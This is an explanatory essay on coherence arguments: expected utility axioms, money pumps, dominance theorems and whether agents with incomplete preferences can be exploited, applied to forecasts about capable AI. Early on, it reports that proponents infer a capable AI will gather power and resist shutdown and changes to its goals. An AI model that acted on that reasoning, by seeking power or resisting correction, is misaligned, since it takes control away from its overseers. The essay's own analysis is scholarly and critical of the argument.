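# What coherence arguments lose when agents violate independence or completeness

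## What is a coherence argument, and what does it assume?

In decision theory, a coherence argument is an argument that an agent must be representable as maximizing expected utility or else risk playing dominated strategies. An agent is anything that makes choices based on what it wants, whether a person or a machine. It is representable as maximizing expected utility if it acts as though it gave every possible outcome a number, called a utility, and always chose the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. A strategy is dominated if another strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

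Philosophers and economists have long used such arguments to defend expected utility theory as a standard of rational choice. The fullest version comes from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Writers on AI safety took up the reasoning for another purpose, to predict what very capable artificial agents will be like. In their hands it has three steps:

1. An agent that is not representable as maximizing expected utility is liable to play dominated strategies.
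2. Sufficiently capable artificial agents will not play dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

*Absolutist AI* (2023), a paper on building AI systems with absolute constraints, lists authors who have made or discussed the argument, from Omohundro in 2008 to Millidge in 2023. Authors who accept the argument's conclusion usually infer that a capable AI will gather resources and power to achieve whatever goals it has, and that it will resist shutdown and changes to those goals.

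Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online introduction by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a small example of the kind of loss at issue. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She swaps the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She now has five apples and one orange, so if she likes apples, she would have done better not to trade. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most two. No single exchange rate is consistent with both trades, and she loses three apples as a result.

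### Lotteries, preferences and the four axioms

To generalize beyond the fruit example, decision theorists start with preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and an outcome describes everything about the world that the agent cares about. A guaranteed outcome also counts as a lottery. We write pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise, where X and Z may themselves be lotteries.

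The basic relation is weak preference, written X ≽ Y, which means that the agent finds X at least as preferable as Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines two further relations from it. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent between them, written X ∼ Y, when both hold. When neither holds, the agent has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap.

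Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. Each applies to all lotteries X, Y and Z, and the probabilities p and q lie strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | An agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
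| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same probability, never changes which the agent prefers. | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p |
| Continuity | When Y lies between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q |

All four axioms can be disputed. Many people violate independence in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. Continuity seems wrong to anyone who thinks that no chance of winning ten dollars could justify a risk of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, however, that the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

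In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved what the axioms amount to when they hold together. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome o a real number, such that for all lotteries X and Y

X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y), where EU(X) = Σ p_X(o) · u(o).

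Here p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The function u is unique except for its zero point and unit, so a · u + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b.

In the proof, completeness and transitivity rank the outcomes from worst to best. Continuity then ensures that, for each outcome in between, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and a gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. That probability serves as the outcome's utility. Suppose someone choosing a holiday likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then the utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 3/4 and 1, or equally well 1, 4 and 5. By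 independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble. Every lottery therefore reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the larger chance.

Because the theorem is an "if and only if", an agent that violates even one of the axioms cannot be represented as an expected utility maximizer. The theorem is not about dominated strategies or exploitation, so the first step of the coherence argument needs support from elsewhere, which another theorem may or may not provide.

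### Indifference and preferential gaps

How strong an assumption completeness is depends on what "preference" means. Economists in the revealed preference tradition equate preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. An agent faced with X and Y has to take one of them, so on this reading whatever it does reveals a preference or a tie, and completeness is almost guaranteed. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instead treat a preference as a judgment that explains a choice, and an agent can lack such a judgment. For example, someone asked whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty may have no view. Many philosophers hold that rationality governs only the comparative judgments a person actually makes and doesn't require anyone to compare every pair of options.

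We can tell indifference from a gap from choices alone by making one of the options slightly better. Gustafsson calls this change a sweetening (an improved Y is written Y+). The reverse is a souring (Y−).

A person who cares only about money has no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollars. If one dollar is added to either pot, the person will prefer that pot. The person is indifferent between the original pots, meaning that they are exactly tied and any improvement to one would break the tie.

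A person might also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album that went missing years ago. Adding one dollar to the egg may not change that, even though the person prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg without it. This lack of preference is a preferential gap rather than indifference, because slightly improving one option need not create a preference for it.

No utility function can reproduce this pattern, because it would rank every pair of options, including pairs the person cannot compare. Let X be the album, Y the egg, and Y+ the egg with the dollar. Since the person prefers neither X nor Y, u(X) must equal u(Y); a larger number for either would represent a preference the person does not have. For the same reason, u(X) must equal u(Y+), so u(Y+) = u(Y). But the person prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, which requires u(Y+) > u(Y), a contradiction.

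Gustafsson treats insensitivity to small changes as part of what a preferential gap is, for good reason. Otherwise, one could relabel all of an expected utility maximizer's indifferences as gaps without making it any more exploitable, and completeness would have no practical content. Nor does an agent have a gap merely because it has never thought about two options. On his account, a preference is a disposition to rank options in a certain way if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. Completeness therefore doesn't require an infinite list in the agent's head, only that every comparison, once made, yields a preference or an exact tie.

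### Decision trees and the cyclic money pump

The losses in coherence arguments build up over several choices, which decision theorists represent as a tree. Squares mark choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and circles mark chance nodes, where an uncertain event determines the branch. Each path through the tree ends in a possible outcome. A plan, or strategy, specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent might reach while following it. A plan is dominated when another available plan leaves the agent better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none.

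A money pump is a sequence of choices, known in advance, in which the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. The standard example is an agent with cyclic preferences (A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A). Gustafsson describes a case where such preferences are at least understandable. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar (A) and two (B), or between two and three (C), and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter.

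In the standard version, the agent starts with A and prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. An exploiter offers it C for A, then B for C, and the agent accepts both trades. The exploiter then offers A−, which is A minus a small payment, for B. Since the agent prefers A to B, there should be some amount, however small, that it would pay to switch, so it accepts this trade too. It now holds A−, when it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

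The loss need not be money, and no exploiter has to gain from it. Arbital repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

As it stands, however, this pump works only against an agent that treats each trade as if it were the last, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. An agent that can see the whole decision tree can reason backward from the end. At the third offer it would swap B for A−, so accepting the second offer would leave it with A−. It prefers C to A−, so it would refuse the second offer and keep C. The first offer is therefore a choice between C and A, and it prefers C. The agent accepts the first trade, refuses the second, and ends with C, having paid nothing.

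Gustafsson's answer, from earlier work with Wlodek Rabinowicz, is to put the payment first. The agent again starts with A. The first offer is to trade A for A−, that is, to pay the exploiter to go away. If the agent refuses, it gets an offer of B for A. If it refuses that too, it gets an offer of C for A. Accepting any offer ends the sequence. Now the same backward reasoning works against the agent:

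- At the last offer it would take C, because it prefers C to A.
- At the middle offer, therefore, the real choice is between B and C, and it would take B.
- At the opening offer the real choice is between A− and B. It prefers A−, so it pays.

The agent would have kept A if it had refused all three offers. Foresight does not help, because it leads the agent to pay. If the agent's preferences stay the same when every option improves by the same small sum, Gustafsson can extend the sequence until the first payment exceeds a million dollars.

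This is a forcing money pump, meaning that the agent's preferences require each losing step. In a non-forcing pump, the preferences permit the losing steps but don't require them. The difference matters little for cyclic preferences, since a forcing pump is available for them, but it is central to the dispute over whether incomplete preferences make an agent vulnerable to money pumps.

The upfront pump is about as strong as these arguments get, but it still assumes that the agent knows the whole tree and that its preferences stay fixed throughout. The agent must also prefer A to B by enough that a sufficiently small cost does not cancel the preference. It must remain rational, and trust itself to remain so, at every node it can reach without an irrational choice. Gustafsson also relies on separability, the requirement that a choice depend only on what is still possible, not on what was turned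 down or failed to happen. Because of separability, the agent takes C at the last offer, where only A and C remain, whatever it intended at the start.

### Three ways of choosing over time

Whether a money pump works depends on how the agent connects its present choice to its later ones. Three approaches appear in the literature, usually illustrated with Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. He would most like to hear them without being tied up and then sail home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. His other option is to have the crew tie him to the mast, which gets him home but humiliates him somewhat.

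Naive choice means picking the plan that looks best now, without asking whether one will later follow it. A naive Ulysses sails unrestrained, intending to go home, and stays on the island. Sophisticated choice means reasoning backward from the end to predict one's later choices, and taking those predictions into account when choosing now. A sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied up. Resolute choice means adopting the plan that is best at the outset and carrying it out even if one later prefers to deviate. A resolute Ulysses sails unrestrained, hears the song, wants to stay, and sails home anyway.

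The agent that pays in the upfront pump is a sophisticated chooser. A resolute agent with the same circular preferences could plan to refuse every offer and stick to that plan, even refusing C at the end although it prefers C to A. It would then keep A and all its money. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational because the agent would be choosing against its own preference at the moment of choice. Defenders of resolute choice reject separability, the principle that only the options still open matter.

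### A requirement of rationality or a forecast about AI

Gustafsson concludes that rational agents must satisfy the axioms. Authors often move from this claim to the prediction that capable AI agents will satisfy them, but that prediction needs different support.

An agent with circular preferences may never meet anyone who offers the trades needed to exploit it, in the right order. For Gustafsson this makes no difference. He assumes that if a set of preferences forces an agent into irrationality in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational everywhere, and he says that he does not aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful. But the probability of such situations does matter for a forecast that agents will lose their circular preferences. Something has to remove those preferences, such as training, competition with other agents or the agent's own decision to change itself.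 It is hard to see why any of these would do so unless the preferences left the agent worse off in situations that it meets or expects to meet. Training may also push the agent toward different preferences. *Absolutist AI* objects that the forecast presupposes a reward that depends only on the value of outcomes, and its own proposal for training does not use such a reward.

The claims can also differ in the other direction. Even if Gustafsson is right that the resolute agent is irrational when it refuses C, the agent has lost nothing that it could have kept. The premise that capable agents avoid dominated strategies therefore gives no reason to expect the agent to change how it chooses, and a machine may keep using an irrational choice rule as long as the rule works.

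Arbital presents the argument as a forecast that a machine much more intelligent than the people watching it will look coherent to them. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve, but these observers will not be able to spot the machine's remaining mistakes. This claim is more modest than the third step of the argument, and it works only if every departure from expected utility maximization involves some waste, visible or not. Arbital describes its demonstrations as intuitive arguments, not theorems.

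On either reading, the case for the other three axioms largely depends on completeness. Gustafsson's money pump for completeness uses none of the other axioms, but his argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence (in the strength that the theorem needs) assumes both, and his argument for continuity assumes the other three. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites this dependence in arguing that coherence arguments are weaker than the alignment literature has often presumed. The pump against strict cycles still works without completeness, as does Gustafsson's pump for a weaker form of independence, which forbids only outright reversals of preference. An agent with preferential gaps is therefore still vulnerable to some money pumps, but most of the case for making it an expected utility maximizer depends on first showing that the gaps themselves are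 costly.

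## Does any theorem show that only expected utility maximizers avoid dominated strategies?

Writers on AI safety have often treated the first step of the coherence argument as established mathematics. In Arbital's introduction, Yudkowsky writes of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all point to the same properties. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to play dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. He reviewed the results that people usually cite. Most either do not concern dominated strategies or constrain only an agent's beliefs, and the one that comes closest assumes complete preferences.

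### Theorems about representation and belief

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem links the four axioms to a utility function, not to dominated strategies. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem has the same form, but it doesn't take probabilities as given, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does. Savage starts with possible states of the world and with acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every state. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, there is a probability function over states and a utility function over outcomes such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey proved a similar result for preferences among propositions, including propositions about what the agent does. Both Savage's theorem and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem have completeness among their axioms, and neither is about dominated strategies.

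Dutch book theorems do involve guaranteed losses, since a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Joe Carlsmith gives an example in *On expected utility, part 4*, using tickets that pay one dollar if a certain candidate wins an election. Someone is equally willing to buy or sell a ticket on candidate A for 30 cents, a ticket on B for 30 cents, and a ticket on "A or B" for 70 cents. A bookmaker buys the first two tickets from this person for 60 cents in total and sells them the third for 70. If A or B wins, the person pays out a dollar and collects a dollar, and if neither wins, no more money changes hands, so they lose ten cents either way.

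Prices that break the laws of probability always allow a set of bets like this. A related theorem shows that agents are also open to such bets if they revise their beliefs by any rule other than conditionalization, the standard way of updating probabilities on evidence. But these results constrain credences (degrees of belief), not preferences among outcomes. An agent whose credences meet both constraints can still have a preferential gap between the wedding album and the Fabergé egg. The theorems also assume something much like completeness, because they require the agent to have a single fair price for every ticket. Someone who would buy at 25 cents and sell at 35, with no preference at the prices in between, has no such price. A reader of Carlsmith's essay also pointed out that an agent can avoid losing bets by refusing all of them.

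Richard Cox's theorem derives probabilities without using bets. Suppose an agent gives every proposition a number for its plausibility. Suppose also that the number for "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A, and rises with each, while the number for "not A" depends only on the number for A and falls as it rises. Then the numbers can be rescaled into probabilities. Carlsmith mentions problems with several statements of the theorem, including Cox's own, but even a flawless version would not constrain preferences.

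### The complete class theorem

The best candidate is the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. An agent does not know which of several possible states of the world it is in. It chooses a policy, a rule for what to do given what it observes, and may randomize. One policy dominates another if its payoff is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. With finitely many states, observations and actions, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected payoff for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states.

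Take two states and four policies:

| Policy | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Expected payoff if the states are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 1 |

R dominates S. Nothing dominates R, because P pays less than R in state 2 and Q pays less in state 1. No mixture dominates R either, because the two payoffs of any mixture add up to at most 6, and only R itself reaches 6. As the theorem requires, R is also the best policy for some probabilities. It is best when the states are equally likely, and at least as good as the others whenever the probability of state 1 is between 1/4 and 3/4. Above that range P is best, below it Q is best, and S is never best.

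If R maximizes expected payoff for some positive probabilities, no policy dominates it, because a policy that did better in one state and no worse in the other would have a higher expected payoff. The converse can be shown by plotting each policy as a point whose coordinates are its two payoffs. Mixtures fill in the four-sided figure with corners P, Q, R and S. A policy that dominated R would lie above it, to its right, or both, and the figure has no points there. A straight line through R therefore separates the figure from that region. One such line is x + y = 6, and rescaling its coefficients, 1 and 1, to add up to one gives the probabilities 1/2 and 1/2.

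The finite setting matters. Abram Demski presented the theorem in *Complete Class* (2018), and a reader objected with the case of someone who must forecast the probability that a coin lands heads and is penalized by the squared error. A forecast of zero is undominated, since every other forecast does worse if the coin lands tails. Yet it is optimal only for someone who assigns heads zero probability. Demski accepted the correction.

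The proof also depends on mixing, as Demski shows with an example much like this one. Without R, neither P nor Q dominates S, because each pays less than S in one of the states. S is still not the best option under any probabilities, since the better of P and Q always has an expected payoff of at least 2. To dominate S we need to mix P and Q, for example with a coin flip, which has an expected payoff of 2 in each state. But this counts an even chance of 4 or 0 as worth 2, as an expected utility maximizer would. Carlsmith notes that the theorem is therefore, from the outset, about wasting expected utility. An agent that violates independence may value the coin flip at less than 1, and then it has no reason to give up S.

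Completeness is needed even earlier, to put numbers in the table. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the agent must either prefer one of any two results within a state or be indifferent between them. Suppose three policies yield the same thing in state 2, but in state 1 one yields the wedding album, another the Fabergé egg, and the third the egg with a dollar. No numbers can represent the preferences of an agent who prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone but has no preference between the album and either one.

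Dominance still applies in this case. The egg with the dollar dominates the egg alone, and the other two policies are undominated. An agent that picks arbitrarily between those two never plays a dominated policy, although no utility function represents its preferences. The proof cannot begin, as Thornley explained to a critic, because without numbers the policies are not points on a graph, so there is no line to draw and no probabilities to read off.

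Demski tries to weaken the assumptions. He starts with a ranking in each state and gets the utilities by applying the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem state by state. He then sketches how to drop independence and continuity, but not completeness. He argues that any violation of independence becomes a dominated choice if each result of a coin flip counts as a separate state. This assumes that the value of what the agent gets in one state doesn't depend on what it would have got in the others, which many people who violate independence would deny.

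Even an agent with complete preferences can avoid dominated options without maximizing expected utility by its own probabilities. An agent that is 99% sure of state 1 expects 3.96 from P and 0.04 from Q, yet Q is undominated, and other probabilities would justify choosing it. With enough possible states, almost any behaviour is undominated. Carlsmith, who credits Katja Grace with the idea, gives the example of someone stabbing a pencil into their own eye, which is undominated if, in some possible world, gods are watching and reward it more than anything else.

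### Omohundro's derivation

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro derives expected utility directly from the absence of vulnerabilities, where other authors begin with axioms. The derivation is in an appendix to *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007), which argues that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work in economics. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, says that Omohundro's work and Yudkowsky's inspired the argument that advanced AI will behave as if maximizing expected utility. Smith (2008), in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability*, summarizes Omohundro's derivation, which has two steps.

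The first step is the familiar money pump against cyclic preferences, from which Omohundro concludes that an agent without vulnerabilities has transitive preferences. The second step concerns lotteries. Suppose an agent values A at ten dollars and B at nothing, but values an even chance of A or B at six dollars. A bookmaker sells it the lottery for six dollars, flips the coin, and buys back whatever the agent won, for ten dollars or for nothing. The bookmaker pays five dollars on average, for an average profit of one dollar per round. If the agent had valued the lottery at four dollars, the bookmaker could have bought it and sold back the prize. Repeating the trade makes a large profit almost certain. Only an agent that values each lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' values is safe.

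Thornley's first objection is that Omohundro overlooks completeness. The money pump in the first step rules out cyclic preferences, but preferences can be intransitive without being cyclic. For example, an agent could prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C. Even transitive preferences need not rank everything, as the album and the egg show. The second step starts from a price for A and a price for B, and an agent with gaps may not have such prices.

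The second objection is that Omohundro overlooks continuity. He describes his argument about lotteries as a simpler variant of one by the economist Jerry Green, but Green assumes every von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom except independence, including continuity. *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory* (Green 1987) considers an outsider who knows an agent's preferences and can offer it swaps while a lottery is partly resolved. If the agent violates independence, there is always some risky starting position from which the outsider can take money with no chance of a loss, provided the outsider can see how the agent's original risk turns out.

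If the agent starts from a position without risk, however, it is safe as long as it never prefers a mixture of two lotteries to both of them. Many agents that violate independence meet this weaker condition, which economists call quasi-convexity. Green therefore claims "only a qualified bolstering of the argument for linearity", where linearity is what independence adds to the other axioms. Omohundro's version omits both the axioms and these qualifications.

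### Is "coherence theorem" a fair name?

Some critics thought Thornley was only disputing the word "theorem". He had said that money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions and theorems don't. One critic replied that every theorem has the form "suppose X, then Y", and offered a simple one. Suppose that for any two possible worlds there is an amount of money, perhaps negative, that an agent would pay to move from the first to the second, and that the agent never loses money overall by moving through several worlds and back to where it started. If it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must then demand payment to move from 3 back to 1. The critic acknowledged that the first assumption includes completeness, because it gives every pair of worlds a price.

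Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but it shows only that the agent's preferences have no cycles, which is much weaker than expected utility maximization. The critic agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but called that sense odd and insisted that a plain-English summary need not list every condition. By then they hardly disagreed about the mathematics. It seems fair to call the complete class theorem a coherence theorem for agents with complete preferences. But leaving out that condition changes what the theorem can support, because the dispute is about whether capable agents will have complete preferences.

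The critic who offered the small theorem shared Thornley's doubts about completeness. Another critic did not, and compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. This critic asked for an example of something that steers the future powerfully without either looking like an expected utility maximizer or playing dominated strategies. Thornley answered that a rock is a poor example of incompleteness, since we can represent it as indifferent between all options. His agents do want things, since they prefer A to A− and merely lack a preference between either of these and B. They can have any number of such gaps, and nothing in this description limits their capabilities. This answers the comparison with the rock, but doesn't show whether such agents would do as well as expected utility maximizers in practice.

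The same critic also made a more ambitious reply, which tries to prove completeness and transitivity before applying the complete class theorem. The critic argued that cyclic preferences are exploitable, and that when an agent has no preference between two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps, since the agent has no reason to object. The critic concluded that this argument and the complete class theorem together give us a coherence theorem after all.

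Thornley pointed out that this, too, rules out only cycles. Another reader then proposed a money pump for the agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. If offered A or C, the agent may take C, then pay a penny to trade C for B and another penny to trade B for A. It ends up with A but is two cents poorer than if it had chosen A at the start. An agent that knows all the offers in advance would foresee this and choose A immediately. However, Thornley conceded that the pump seems to work on an agent that does not know the later offers, and that he had become less sure that a forecast about real AI systems should assume they know the offers in advance. This gives some reason to expect capable agents to have transitive preferences, but none yet to expect them to have complete ones.

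In the money pump for completeness, the exploiter offers to swap the agent's A for B, and then B for A−. The pump is non-forcing because the agent's preferences permit both swaps but require neither. Thornley's agent refuses the second swap because it takes account of what it has already turned down. The combined proof therefore needs the further premise that an agent with a preferential gap will at least sometimes accept both swaps.

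## Can an agent be money-pumped for having incomplete preferences?

The money pump against preferential gaps takes two trades. Whether it counts against the gaps depends on whether the agent may consider what it gave up in the first trade when deciding on the second.

### The single-souring pump

The simplest case comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, and Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. Let A be the Fabergé egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the wedding album. The agent prefers A to A− and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and knows in advance what it will be offered:

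- At node 1 it can keep A, which ends the sequence, or swap A for B.
- At node 2, which it reaches only by swapping, it can keep B or swap B for A−.

The agent can therefore end with A, B or A−. A plan that ends with A− is dominated, because the agent could have kept A, which is the same egg plus a dollar. A plan that ends with B is not dominated, because the agent does not prefer A to B.

The agent does not prefer A to B or B to A−, so neither swap on its own goes against its preferences. If it makes both, it has paid a dollar for the egg it already had. An agent that tosses a fair coin whenever it lacks a preference will do this a quarter of the time.

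But the pump is non-forcing, since the agent can also keep A or stop at B without choosing anything it likes less than an available alternative. Gustafsson adds that the single-souring pump is a poor way to make money, because the agent may well stop at B. The exploiter has then traded an album for an egg and a dollar, a trade the exploiter may not have wanted.

### The single-sweetening pump and the status-quo rule

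An agent can avoid the loss by trading only for things it strictly prefers to what it already has. In his essay "Why Subagents?", the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes such agents, including someone who never wants to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. He models an agent of this kind as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. Markets work in a similar way, since nobody has to accept a trade that leaves them worse off. A later essay, "Why Not Subagents?", recalls Wentworth's conclusion that a market can be inexploitable without maximizing any utility function.

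Under this status-quo rule, the agent in the single-souring pump keeps A because it does not prefer B. More generally, the agent only trades for things it prefers to what it has, so if its strict preferences are transitive, it can never end with something it considers worse than what it started with.

The status-quo rule leads to a dominated plan in the single-sweetening pump, where the offers are slightly different. The agent starts with the egg alone, now called A, and A+ is the egg with a dollar. It prefers A+ to A and has gaps between B, the album, and each of them. It is first offered B in exchange for A. If it accepts, it is then offered A+ in exchange for B. Under the status-quo rule, it refuses B because it does not prefer B to A, and the sequence ends. It keeps A when it could have had A+ by accepting both offers.

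Looking ahead does not help the agent as long as it keeps the rule. It can foresee that, once it holds the album, it will refuse to swap it for the egg and dollar, since it has a preferential gap between those too. Accepting the first offer would therefore leave it with the album, which it does not prefer to the egg, so it keeps the egg. It never gets the egg and dollar, because that would take two trades and the rule allows neither.

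How much this matters is debatable. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker, J, expects many real systems to avoid money pumps but few to take every certain gain. The other, N, replies that path-dependent preferences make a system pass up certain gains, which gives optimizing systems an obvious reason to avoid such preferences. N expects a market of sufficiently competent participants not to pass up those gains. J may be right about most existing systems, but N's standard is the relevant one for forecasts about very capable agents, because a plan that ends with A is dominated whether or not the agent started with A.

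The rule also depends on there being a status quo. A reader asked Wentworth what the pizza eater would choose if offered pepperoni or mushroom while holding neither. He answered that the preferences don't determine the choice, which depends on internal structure that a description of the preferences leaves out. This makes the rule incomplete as advice for an agent that has to choose, though his answer may be a fair description of a market.

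### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley proposes a different policy, under which an agent that has turned down an option X never chooses anything strictly worse than X. In the single-souring pump, the agent may keep A or swap it for B. If it swaps, it has turned down A, so it must refuse A− and keep B. Either way it avoids the dominated plan, and unlike the status-quo rule, the policy lets it take the album.

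In the single-sweetening pump, an agent that keeps A at the first offer has not yet been offered A+, so it also needs a forward-looking rule against settling for something strictly worse than an option it could have later. Both rules follow from a more general one by Sami Petersen, which excludes every sequence of trades that another available sequence dominates. An agent that follows Petersen's rule will accept the album and may then keep it or trade it for the egg and dollar.

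A policy like this would be less attractive if it sometimes made the agent act against its own preferences, as resolute choice can. Thornley offers a proof that it never does. Suppose the agent can take X at node 1 or go on to node 2, where it must choose between Y and Z. Suppose it goes on, and the policy then makes it choose Z even though it prefers Y.

1. The policy excludes Y only if Y is strictly worse than X, so X ≻ Y.
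2. The agent prefers Y to Z, so Y ≻ Z.
3. If strict preference is transitive, it follows that X ≻ Z.
4. Both options at node 2 are therefore worse than X. An agent that knew this and reasoned backward would have taken X at node 1, which contradicts the supposition that it went on.

The same reasoning works when node 2 offers more options. If the agent has turned down nothing better than Z and prefers Y to Z, it has turned down nothing better than Y either. So if the policy allows an option, it also allows any option the agent prefers to it. In a longer tree, before turning anything down, the agent must also check that it will still be able to reach an outcome that isn't worse than anything it has turned down.

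Each of Thornley's three assumptions is needed. Step 3 needs strict preference to be transitive. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a gap between X and Z. If it has turned down X, the policy excludes Y and leaves it with Z, which it likes less than Y. Step 4 needs the other two assumptions, that the agent knows the tree in advance and can reason backward. Without them, the agent might turn down X and only then discover that everything left is worse. Thornley thinks such a loss reflects the agent's ignorance or poor reasoning and need not count against its preferences.

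How much foresight the agent needs depends on the pump. In the single-souring pump, it needs only memory, because even if the offer of A− comes as a surprise, it can recall that it used to have A and refuse. In the single-sweetening pump, an agent that doesn't know about A+ may keep A and miss out on A+. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that, unknown to you, would have won.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

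Gustafsson agrees that nothing forces the agent to lose in the single-souring pump. He still considers the permitted loss damning, because the reasoning needed to avoid it makes the agent pay in a different sequence of offers.

He starts by claiming that an agent acts irrationally if it makes both swaps knowing what is coming. If its beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the two choices must be irrational. People make each choice at a particular moment, so a rule that forbids making both swaps but never rules out either one could not help anyone avoid the loss.

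Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample in which an agent is undecided between two complete rankings, one with B above A and A above A−, and the other with A above A− and A− above B. Swapping A for B is an improvement on the first ranking, and swapping B for A− is an improvement on the second, but making both swaps leaves the agent worse off on either ranking. Gustafsson replies that the example as stated has the agent treat each swap in isolation. He also repeats his main point, that the irrationality of making both swaps would still not guide the agent at any moment.

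By separability, the second swap cannot be the irrational one, because at node 2 the agent can no longer have A, and A− is no worse than B, the only alternative. Gustafsson calls the earlier loss of A a sunk cost. He considers the reply that an agent should assume its past choices were rational and therefore pick B, since only that choice would make the first swap look sensible. But he sees no reason why the agent should care, at node 2, whether the first swap was rational.

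That leaves the first swap, in which the agent gave up something it prefers to what it ended up with. Gustafsson also holds that whether a choice is rational can depend on what the agent expects to do afterwards, but not on what it actually does. He previously argued that the first swap is irrational if the agent goes on to take A− and permissible if it stops at B. In his book, he drops that view and concludes that the first swap is irrational in both cases.

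A rational agent would therefore keep A, and the single-souring pump would fail. Gustafsson generalizes this into a rule of precaution, which says that an agent should not pass up an option if doing so might lead to something worse and cannot lead to anything better. Here "might lead" covers only outcomes the agent could reach without choosing irrationally later. The rule also gives the right answer in the single-sweetening pump. There, passing up A might lead to something better and cannot lead to anything worse, so the agent should go on.

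Precaution does not help in a variant by the economist Peter Hammond, where the agent first picks one of two branches. One branch offers A− or B, and the other offers A or B−. Whichever branch it picks, the agent may end up with a soured option when the other branch offered the unsoured version. But this pump is also non-forcing.

To get a forcing pump, Gustafsson gives the agent four offers in a row, each in exchange for the A it starts with: A−, then A−− (A minus two small payments), then B, then B−. Accepting any of them ends the sequence. The agent has gaps between every version of A and every version of B, so the gap must persist despite small losses on both sides. Gustafsson defends this requirement by arguing that whatever makes the comparison perplexing should be symmetrical.

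The table starts with the last offer because the agent reasons backward. It compares an agent that accepts separability and precaution with one that follows Thornley's policy.

| Offer | Agent that accepts separability | Agent that follows Thornley's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth: B− for A | May take B− or keep A | Keeps A, because it has turned down B |
| Third: B for A | Takes B, because refusing might lead to B− and cannot lead to anything better than B | May take B or go on and keep A |
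| Second: A−− for A | May take A−− or go on and take B | Refuses, because it has turned down A− |
| First: A− for A | Takes A−, because refusing might lead to A−− and cannot lead to anything better than A− | Refuses, because it will end with A or B, and A is better than A− while B is no worse |

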